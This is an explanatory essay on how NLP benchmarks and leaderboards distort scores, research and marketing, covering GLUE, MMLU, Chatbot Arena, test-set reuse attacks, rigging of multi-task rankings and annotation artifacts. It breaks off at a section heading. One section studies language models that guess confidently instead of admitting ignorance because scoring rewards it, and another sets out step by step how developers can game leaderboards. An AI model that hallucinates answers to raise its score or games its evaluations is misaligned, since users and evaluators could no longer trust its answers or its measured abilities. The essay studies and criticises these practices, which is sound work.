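# How Popular NLP Benchmarks Distort Scores, Research and Marketing

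## What NLP benchmarks are and the three complaints against them

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to handle human language, for tasks such as translation, transcription, question answering and writing. A benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule that a research community uses to compare systems on a task. Because every system is tested on the same data and scored by the same rule, separate research groups can tell whose method did better. Researchers report benchmark scores in their papers, and companies quote them when they launch products. Leaderboards rank systems publicly by score, which creates an ongoing competition. Critics say this competition has distorted the scores, the research behind them and the marketing claims based on them.

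### From a sentence pair to a leaderboard score

*GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation; Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark of nine English tasks assembled from existing datasets. In one of them, Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), the system receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a later benchmark with the same RTE data, gives an example. The first sentence reports that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, died of lung cancer. The second is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The correct label is that the second does not follow. Reeve did have an accident, a fall from a horse, but nobody could learn that from the first sentence, so a system that answers from general knowledge gets the pair wrong.

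RTE has about 2,500 labelled pairs for training, when a system adjusts itself to examples. Another 3,000 or so make up the test set, which developers use only for scoring. A metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a number. RTE's metric is accuracy, the share of pairs the system labels correctly, and guessing gets about 50%.

To enter the ranking, a developer runs the system on the test sentences and uploads its answers to GLUE's website, which scores them. For four of the nine tasks, the test labels have never been public. The site accepts only two submissions a day from each user, because a developer with unlimited tries could gradually infer the hidden labels. The best score so far on a benchmark is called the state of the art.

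The leaderboard ranks systems by their average score over all nine tasks. The table gives the scores of the strongest reference system that Wang and colleagues trained themselves. Where a task has two metrics, the table gives their mean.

| Task | What the system decides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical English | 33.6 |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 90.4 |
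| MRPC | whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 81.2 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 73.7 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 73.3 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither | 74.3 |
| QNLI | whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question | 79.8 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 58.9 |
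| WNLI | whether a sentence still follows after a noun replaces its pronoun | 65.1 |
| **Average** | | **70.0** |

The 70.0 is an average of scores that are not on the same scale. CoLA's 33.6 is a correlation coefficient times 100, on which guessing earns zero, while guessing on RTE earns about 50. A system can score 65.1 on WNLI by always giving the more common answer. None of the reference systems did better, so the researchers entered 65.1 for all of them. A gain of nine points on any task raises the average by one point, however hard the gain was to achieve. SuperGLUE averages its tasks the same way because, as Wang and colleagues explain, they had no fair criterion for weighting them.

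### How shared tests came to language research

Shared tests were largely an answer to a funding problem. Liberman's *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the IBM speech researcher, begins the story with John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 a committee under Pierce persuaded the US government to stop paying for machine translation research. Three years later Pierce published a letter that did even more damage to speech recognition. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote. His more serious charge was that the field did not accumulate knowledge, because teams built elaborate systems that did little or failed in obscure ways, and nobody learned anything clear from them.

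Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, and his group got round this by running rival algorithms on the same fixed training and test material and comparing the results with an automatic metric. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a speech recognition programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, extended the method to a competition among research groups, which became known as the common task framework. Raji, Bender and colleagues list its parts in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of modern benchmarks: a public training dataset, enrolled competitors who try to learn a prediction rule from it, and a scoring referee to whom they submit the rule. GLUE has the same three parts, with its website as the referee.

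TIMIT, a speech dataset that the textbook chapter *Datasets* describes in detail, was one of the first products of the DARPA programme. It holds about five hours of recordings, with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. It already had the split into training and test data that later benchmarks copied.

Funders wanted the framework because it protected them from Pierce's accusation. They could point to a falling error rate even when no product was in sight, which according to Liberman justified stable funding for decades. Newcomers also benefited because the tasks and data were ready to use. Many researchers disliked the frequent tests at first and said they felt back in kindergarten. But the computer scientist Kenneth Church, quoted in *Datasets*, recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year came to test themselves every hour. Church also mentions that Wayne's scheme made it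 easy to produce "plots which help sell the research program to potential sponsors", so programme managers were using scores to persuade people with money from the beginning.

Liberman credits the method with many small improvements that, over decades, made speech recognition and machine translation workable without any major breakthrough. He admires the method, and his claim can't be tested because nobody can rerun those decades without the shared tests. But the tasks suited the method. People who dictate letters want fewer wrong words, and counting the wrong words measures that fairly directly.

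### What the popular benchmarks contain

Later benchmarks tested abilities that are harder to define. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. The system reads a paragraph and a question and must pick out the words in the paragraph that answer it. For example, when asked what makes precipitation fall, it should pick out "gravity" from a passage on precipitation. The metric, F1, gives partial credit when the system's answer shares words with the correct one. People scored 86.8%. The researchers' own system scored 51.0%, and within months another team's system reached 70.3%.

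GLUE tested systems only on single sentences and pairs of sentences, and they quickly caught up with people. By early July 2019 the best GLUE score was 88.4, against 87.1 for the non-experts researchers had tested. Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE in response. Its eight tasks are the two hardest from GLUE, one of them in a new format, and six others, several with longer texts. In one, the system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses the likelier cause, that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. In another, it must tell whether "board" has the same sense in "room and board" as in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. At the launch, people averaged 89.8 and the best reference system 71.5. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that systems had essentially closed that gap too about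 a year later. GLUE and SuperGLUE each took about a year to come close to saturation, the point at which leading systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them.

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced a much broader test, usually called MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, each with four options. In the standard procedure, the model first sees up to five sample questions with their answers. It then assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. Random guessing would score 25% on average, and the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9%.

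GPT-3 scored higher on MMLU than crowdworkers, who got 34.5%, but lower than the researchers' estimate of about 89.8% for experts, which rests partly on educated guesses. A claim that a model is "better than people" on MMLU can therefore describe very different scores. The benchmark is still widely used. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) calls it standard and analyses 4,272 models' answers to its questions.

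Students gathered the MMLU questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing exams. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of web text, so the training data of a model tested on MMLU may include some of those questions. The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data is called contamination. A contaminated model can reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out.

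Pairwise voting sites avoid a fixed list of questions. The best known is Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four buttons with which the visitor then votes: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The names appear only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain how votes become a ranking. Each model gets a strength, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths, a and b:

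P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two models have equal strengths, each has an even chance of winning a vote, and if A's strength is 1 higher, A has a 73% chance. The researchers choose the strengths that best fit all the votes and calculate a range of uncertainty for each. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own, so models with overlapping ranges may share a rank. A developer cannot simply collect the answers in advance, because the requests keep changing and have no correct answers. The score records which replies visitors preferred. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

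Coding tests such as HumanEval are at the other extreme. The model writes a program, software runs it on a set of test cases, and the program passes or fails.

"NLP benchmark" now covers most tests of language models, including microeconomics questions and programming exercises that would have looked out of place in GLUE. The same models are now tested on all of these. New benchmarks appear and fall "with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

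### The argument of Raji and colleagues

Raji and colleagues criticize benchmarks presented as measures of general ability, using GLUE and the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet as their cases. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. He finds a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outdoors. They argue that every dataset is finite in the same way, because somebody picked its examples for some purpose. This is harmless when the task is just as specific, but it becomes a problem when readers take the score to measure "language understanding".

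Construct validity is how far a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Raji and colleagues find GLUE's construct validity weak because it covers only English, mixes knowledge of the language with knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit, and leaves out pragmatics (what speakers mean beyond their literal words) and the proper handling of negation. They also object that its tasks were chosen for convenience from some 30 proposals, but that selection was for SuperGLUE, whose makers dropped many proposals because of licences, complicated formats or a lack of room for improvement. The point about negation is only half right, since GLUE comes with a hand-written diagnostic set that includes negation, though results on it do not count toward the total score.

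That diagnostic set provides some of the best early evidence for the critics. When the top GLUE score passed the human figure in 2019, systems scored 0.42 on the diagnostic set's correlation measure and people scored 0.80, according to Wang and colleagues. The people were NLP researchers, but their expertise probably explains little of the gap, because crowdworkers later scored 0.77 on a version with two labels instead of three.

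GLUE's defenders can reply that its makers wanted systems that carry knowledge from one task to another. Raji and colleagues accept that the benchmark can show such transfer across the tasks it includes. The disagreement is over how well success on those nine tasks predicts success on others.

The three complaints concern how the research community uses such scores. One is about competitive testing. Raji and colleagues write that chasing the state of the art favours small empirical gains over testing hypotheses, and they cite a warning that putting too much weight on metrics leads to manipulation and gaming. They also borrow the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's argument against averages, which is that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom wants 99% or more. Researchers can most readily test the part of this complaint about teaching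 to the test, which means raising a benchmark score by fitting the test's particular content or format without a matching gain in the ability the test is meant to measure.

Another complaint is "steering", the pull that a favoured benchmark exerts on which problems and methods researchers choose. In the 1960s, chess led AI researchers to focus on programs that search deep trees of possible moves and to neglect other problems and approaches. Critics say that general benchmarks pull researchers toward large models that use a lot of computing power. BERT, an influential language model from 2018, first showed its strength on GLUE. The critics grant that sponsors often create benchmarks in order to redirect research, as the US government did in the 1990s when it spent more than $6.5 million on a face recognition challenge. Steering alone therefore doesn't prove harm, and critics also need a reason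 to think that the neglected work was worth doing.

The third complaint is that companies use scores to justify products. Marketing presents a benchmark result as evidence of how a system will perform in use, as when Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed human performance on SuperGLUE. An average score can hide poor results for minority groups. Baidu cheated on ImageNet to improve its claims. Companies can also mislead buyers without cheating through selective reporting, which means publishing only the results, model versions or benchmarks that look best.

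These complaints do not amount to a call to abolish benchmarks. "We do not deny the utility of such benchmarks," Raji and colleagues write, and they call the effective development of benchmarks critical to progress in machine learning. They would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as audits and error analysis. Some who credit benchmarks with the field's progress, such as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, agree that benchmarks need repair.

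### What evidence each complaint needs

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* is a position paper that relies on examples and the arguments of other critics. Several of the examples, including chess and ImageNet, are not about language. More evidence is needed to show that the complaints hold for NLP.

Teaching to the test means raising a score without raising the ability it is meant to measure. A high or fast-rising score is not enough to show this, because a better system would produce the same result. Someone has to measure the ability again, with new questions of the same kind or reworded versions of the old ones. If a model gets 90% on the published test and 80% on a new one, its developers may have fitted the old test, or the new questions may simply be harder. Testing other models helps to distinguish these explanations. If they all lose about ten points and keep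 their order, a result known as ranking replication, the published scores may be too high for every model but still show which system is better. If one model falls much further than its rivals, it probably gained more than they did from the particular content of the old test.

Steering is harder to establish because it is partly a claim about research that nobody did. The evidence has to show that researchers would have chosen differently without the benchmark. The number of papers that use GLUE shows only that GLUE was popular, and their authors might have built the same large models anyway. Stronger evidence would be testimony from researchers about why they took up or dropped a project, or a shift in topics or methods that followed a benchmark and didn't occur in similar fields without one.

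The complaint about products holds only if a score led a buyer or reader to believe something false about a product. A flattering number in an advertisement shows that the seller tried to create such a belief, but some buyers will ignore the number and run their own trials. Others may be wrong about the product even though the number is accurate, for instance if they take a record score on SuperGLUE to mean that the software will understand their customers' letters. Checking the score therefore can't settle this complaint, and someone has to find out what buyers took it to mean.

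## What theory predicts when scores become targets

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists Goodhart's law among the standard objections to benchmarks. The law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is too vague to test as a prediction, and word error rate remained a useful measure through decades as a target for speech researchers. A testable version has to specify what developers do to raise the score, how many points they can gain that way, and what would stop them. Since 2015, theorists have worked out several such accounts, which rest on different assumptions and apply to different benchmarks.

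### Reusing a test set

Every leaderboard score reveals a little about the hidden test labels. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, worked out how much a determined entrant could learn from these scores. Their "boosting attack" requires no knowledge of the task.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and an entrant submits 1,000 lists of answers, flipping a coin for every answer. The scores scatter around 50%, typically by about 1.6 points. The entrant then reverses all the answers in any list that scored below 50%, so a 49% becomes a 51%. This raises the average score to about 51.3%. For the final entry, the entrant answers each question the way most of the 1,000 lists now do.

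That entry scores about 79%. Each list has a 51.3% chance of being right on any one question, so on average 513 lists are right, 13 more than half. The count varies across questions with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only when the count falls 13 or more below its average, or 0.8 standard deviations, which happens on about 21% of questions. On new questions the same procedure scores 50%, because each list has only a 50% chance of being right there.

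In Blum and Hardt's version, the entrant throws away lists that score below 50% instead of reversing them, which wastes half the information and would give a final score of about 71% in the example. They prove that the gain over 50% is at least of order √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test questions. With reversing, the gain is roughly 0.32 × √(k/n) as long as it is small, so 100 submissions are enough to reach 60% on 1,000 questions. On a test the size of GLUE's RTE, two submissions a day for a year would produce a score of about 65%, against 58.9 for the strongest reference system. Rounding the published scores offers little protection, because the proof still holds when each score is off by up to 1/√n, or about 3 points on 1,000 questions.

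The usual statistical guarantee for a hidden test fails here because it assumes that developers finalize their systems before seeing any scores. If they finalize 1,000 systems in advance, there is a 95% chance that none of the scores on 1,000 questions is off by more than about 7 points. The luckiest of the 1,000 coin-flip lists would score only about 55%. The majority vote is off by 29 points because the entrant used earlier scores to build it.

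Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what the website reveals. If a new entry beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, the site shows the new score, rounded. Otherwise it shows the old best again. The coin-flipping entrant then sees the same number after most submissions and cannot tell which lists to reverse. Because each improvement must exceed the margin, a team's score can rise only a limited number of times, which limits how much the team can learn however often it submits. With k submissions and n test examples, the guaranteed error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so extra submissions add little to the error. In practice, Blum and Hardt set the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two entries, so the organisers have no parameter to tune.

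They tested the rule in a simulated contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. With ordinary scoring, the attack pushed the public score further from the truth with every batch of submissions, while the Ladder kept the error within what luck alone would produce. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and the Ladder barely changed the ranking. Those entrants had hardly overfitted (fitted their systems to accidents of the public test data), so the replay shows only that the rule does little harm in an honest contest.

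*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that an entrant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission, and that guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take about a million test items, far more than most competitions have. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an entrant who adds one ingredient at a time, keeps each one that makes the displayed score jump, and ends up with a system that fits the public test by chance. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added randomness to the rule and reduced the error from order n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), where n is the number of test items. If the constants are similar, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would then take about 100,000 items. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) proposes that analysts access the hidden data only through a differentially private algorithm,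 one whose answers hardly depend on any single record.

This is what an entrant could do by trying to cheat. The attack works best on yes/no questions, where reversing a wrong answer makes it right, whereas a wrong answer to a four-option question still leaves three candidates. Blum and Hardt also note that developers are in effect already following the Ladder if they consult the leaderboard only to see whether a new system clearly beats their last one. That may be why *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle contests. But the theory assumes that an organiser holds the labels and can limit the scores it gives out. With a public benchmark such as MMLU, developers can score as many versions as they like on their own machines.

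### Picking the best of many versions

A developer can also gain points without learning anything about the labels, by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) makes the general argument in a critique of Chatbot Arena, where some companies tested many private versions before a launch. Suppose a measured score is a version's true strength plus a random error that averages zero. A single version's score is then right on average. If a developer tests two equally strong versions and publishes the higher score, that score is never below the first version's and is sometimes above it, so its average is higher than the true strength. Testing more such versions raises the average further.

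The gain from picking the best-scoring of several versions depends on the number of votes. In 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, one model's share has a standard error of √(0.25/3,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. Chatbot Arena rates models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Near an even match, one percentage point of votes is worth about 7 points on that scale, so the standard error of a rating is about 6 points. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 50 identical versions would appear about 14 points stronger than it is.

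Few users would notice a true lead of 14 points, which means winning 52% of the votes, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking. Most of the gain comes from the first ten versions, with about 4 points for the best of two and 10 for the best of ten. Four times as many votes would halve all these gains. The calculation assumes that the opponents' strengths are known and that nobody votes for a tie.

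*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this on the real site in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without disclosing that they were the same. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable.

Their simulation gives much larger gains, but one passage reports about 100 points for ten versions and another about 50 points for twenty, so neither figure is reliable. The simulated versions also differ in true strength, so part of the gain comes from finding and releasing a stronger version, which is a legitimate reason to test several.

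If the organisers discarded the private votes and rated the published version again with new ones, the 14 points that come from random error would disappear on average. But developers who pick the top scorer also select for whatever the site's visitors like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* mentions a released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with no questions about Chaucer and dozens about Star Trek. A version that is unusually good at answering Star Trek questions will do well with the next visitors too.

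Suppose 50 versions are equally useful to customers but differ in how well they suit these visitors, and the differences are as large as the random error. The winner would appear about 20 points above average. About 10 of those points would disappear with new votes, and the other 10 would remain as long as the same kind of people voted on the same kind of questions. Showing that the remaining points don't reflect usefulness would require different questions or different judges. On a benchmark with a fixed test set, even the lucky part of the gain can persist, because rerunning the same model on the same questions mostly reproduces the same luck.

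### Gains that do not change the ranking

Even perfectly accurate scores could lead developers to build the wrong things. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, analyse this with the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They treat both leaderboards and practitioners, the people who use language models, as consumers of models. They admit that it is odd to call a leaderboard a consumer, but this lets them compare what ranks a model highly with what makes it useful. They assume only that greater accuracy, speed or compactness never makes a model less useful to practitioners if everything else stays the same.

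In their model, a leaderboard's utility depends only on rank, so an improvement that overtakes no other entry adds no utility, although it may help a practitioner. In their example, a simple word-sequence model scores 78% on a task, an older type of neural network scores 81%, and a large BERT-based model holds the record with 92%. Many practitioners might prefer a small, fast model that scores 85%, but its developer will not get the record. On SNLI, an older leaderboard for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, most submitted models scored over 85% and were very large.

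The ranking also leaves out the cost of using a model. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), set records on several tasks when most researchers could not reproduce it and could use it only through a restricted service. A ranking based on one test set also gives no credit for robustness, such as coping with hostile inputs, handling unfamiliar kinds of text, or working equally well for all groups of people, unless the test measures it.

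Developers have motives other than leaderboard rank, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps 97% of the original's measured language understanding, and its makers built it without a reward from a leaderboard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that there would be more such models if leaderboards rewarded them. That is plausible, but the theory can't predict how many more, because it describes the preferences of two consumers and leaves out the developers who decide what to build. Predicting how far a leaderboard steers research would require knowing how much those developers care about rank compared with sales, computing bills or curiosity.

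Ethayarajh and Jurafsky ask leaderboards to require figures for each model's size, speed and energy use. They don't propose a better ranking formula, because practitioners want different things and could use these figures to re-rank the models themselves. Some rankings now come close to this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, publishes a cost per task alongside its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol performs on a par with the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Buyers can use that information, although cost still doesn't affect a model's position in the index.

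### Why guessing pays

Most rankings also ignore whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual scoring discourages models from declining. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

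On most benchmarks, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing raises the expected score however small p is. For example, a model that knows 60% of the answers on a test with four options per question scores 60% if it declines the rest. If it guesses the rest at random, it scores 70% on average, and about 30% of its answers are false.

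A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). A test designer who wants answers only above a confidence of t therefore sets c/(1 + c) equal to t, which gives

c = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) A threshold of zero gives no penalty, which is the ordinary scoring rule.

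Several national exams penalize wrong answers or have done so in the past, including the older American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want to add such penalties to the benchmarks that developers already care about and to state the confidence threshold in each question. A model that judges its own confidence well could then do best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a harsher one favors more cautious models, and researchers would have to argue about which penalty was right.

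Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair reply that contains falsehoods. Tests for hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help, because a model trained to admit ignorance would score higher on those tests but lower on nearly all the others.

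The proof is trivial, as they acknowledge, but the assumption that developers train their models to do well on such tests is open to dispute. They use scoring only to explain why later training fails to remove falsehoods, which they argue first arise when a model learns from a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage, even if the text has no errors. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, and blaming the field's tests is convenient for a company whose models guess a lot. This doesn't weaken the proof, but it is a reason to look hard at the evidence for the assumption about training.

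Some relevant evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. Its index runs from −100 to 100, rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and leaving declined questions neutral. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, so the penalty equals the reward. By the formula above, guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. The table shows rates from autumn 2026. The OpenAI figures are from November and the others are from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October.

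| Model | Developer | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

The rate excludes questions the model gets right, so it does not measure how often the model is wrong overall. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on this test, so it has fewer questions to guess on than a less knowledgeable model.

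A simple version of the theory doesn't easily explain the spread in rates. All three companies face the same popular benchmarks, yet their rates run from 4% to 59%, so much must depend on each company's own choices. Kalai and colleagues could still be right that different scoring would lower the rates everywhere. Comparing the companies can't settle that, because they all work under the same scoring.

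Their other claim, that a single test which penalises guessing gets outweighed, fits the Intelligence Index well. In the current version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the score, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not guessing. If the 5% falls in proportion to the guessing rate, a model that answers half the questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest can raise its index score with another guess only when its confidence is above about 67%. Blind guessing on this test therefore lowers a model's index score, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high rank on the previous version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. But eight other tests make up the remaining 85%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, even though its guessing rate was five times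 as high.

### Rigging a ranking over many tasks

Indexes of this kind, like GLUE and MMLU before them, combine many tests into one ranking, and the way they combine them affects how easily a developer can rig the result. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats such a ranking as an election in which the models are the candidates and each task is a voter who ranks them. A developer who trains a model on a task's test data moves that model up in one voter's ranking and leaves the order of its rivals unchanged. This form of manipulation is called shift bribery in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

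Gordienko and colleagues measure a ranking's robustness by the smallest number of tasks that a developer must train on to put a given model first. When the ranking uses a plain average, the developer does best to start with the tasks that have the most room for improvement and stop once the total gain closes the gap. On GLUE, one task can be enough. The benchmark's strongest reference system averaged 70.0 over nine tasks, so it would need 45 more points in total to catch a rival averaging 75.0. It scored only 33.6 on CoLA, the grammar task, so a perfect score there would add 66.4 points and raise its average to 77.4.

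They compared averaging with three other rules. One ranks models by median task score. Pairwise majority puts a model first if it matches or beats every rival on at least half of the tasks. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. They applied all four rules to the results of 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tasks the developer of a typical (median) model would have to train on to reach first place.

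| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the most robust because a large gain on one task has little effect on it. A model that already beats 80% of its rivals on a task can add at most 20 points to its win rate there, even if its accuracy rises from 30% to 100%.

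A typical model is far from first place, though, and developers who are already close are probably the most tempted to cheat. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could reach the top by cheating on five subjects or fewer under averaging, but only one could under mean win rate, and it must be the model already in first place. So mean win rate keeps its advantage near the top, although on MMLU this rests on only two models. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could reach the top by cheating on at most five tasks under averaging, compared with about 0.5% under mean win rate.

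Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case as the number of tasks grows. This doesn't protect real benchmarks, because standard optimisation software can find the exact answer for 24 or 57 tasks. The researchers used such software to produce their own figures.

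A serious drawback of mean win rate is that a model's position depends on which other models are in the ranking. Suppose that model A leads B clearly on one task and B leads A narrowly on another, so that they tie. If someone adds several weak models that score between A and B on the first task and below both on the second, A moves ahead, although neither A nor B has changed. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leading ones, and that greater variety among the tasks makes a ranking more sensitive to such irrelevant changes. HELM, a large suite of language model tests, first used mean win rate but adopted average scores for a new version in 2025, partly for this reason. By Gordienko and colleagues' measure, the change made the ranking easier to rig.

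The analysis deliberately favors the developer who cheats by assuming that training on a task's data produces a perfect score on that task and lowers no other scores. In practice, the gain may be partial and other scores may fall. The analysis also assumes that rival developers do nothing. Gordienko and colleagues cite another 2026 model, by Chen and colleagues, in which rivals also compete for higher scores. The designer of a benchmark first sets the rules, and developers then decide how much to invest in raising their scores on it. Chen and colleagues ask whether this competition reaches a stable outcome and whether the final ranking reflects the models' underlying ability. The ranking may not reflect ability if some developers can invest much more than others in preparing for the test.

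## Experiments that change the test or the training data

To check whether training has raised a model's benchmark score without a matching gain in ability, some researchers give the same model new or reworded questions. Others change the training data and rerun the same benchmark. Results from the second method are harder to interpret, because new training data can change the model's ability as well as its score.

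### Clues in half a question

In SNLI, as in GLUE's MNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. SNLI's makers showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple classifier, based only on words and word pairs, on the workers' sentences without the captions. The task should be impossible without the captions, so the classifier should do no better than always giving the most common label, which scores 34.3%. It scored 67.0%. On MNLI it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

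The clues came from the habits of people working quickly. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the false sentence says she is not taking money for them, and the possibly true one says she sells them to help provide for her family. Across the dataset, words like "nobody" and "never" signal a false sentence, while an added purpose or reason signals a possibly true one. True sentences tend to be short and vague, with "animal" in place of "dog". The instructions probably encouraged this, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

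Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which the classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. They ran three leading models that use both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap doesn't quite prove this, because items with doubtful or wrong labels would also tend to end up in the hard group, and even a model that ignored the clues might score lower there. A model that used only the clues would do very badly on the hard items, so the best model, at 72.7%, was clearly using the captions as well.

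Such a dataset is difficult to repair. If its makers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mainly in sentences with the other two labels and becomes a clue to those. The problem was also widespread. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which models given only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets for this task.

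Later datasets have had mixed success. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote sentences to fool a strong model. In the last two of its three rounds, RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, scored about 42% with only the second sentence, so the clues helped much less than in SNLI. But it scored only about 43% with both sentences. Using language models as the writers made the problem worse. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained on only the second sentences of SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4 produces the crowdworkers' telltale words even more reliably than they did. SNLI itself still has its clues, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of a contradiction.

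### Right answers from a bad rule

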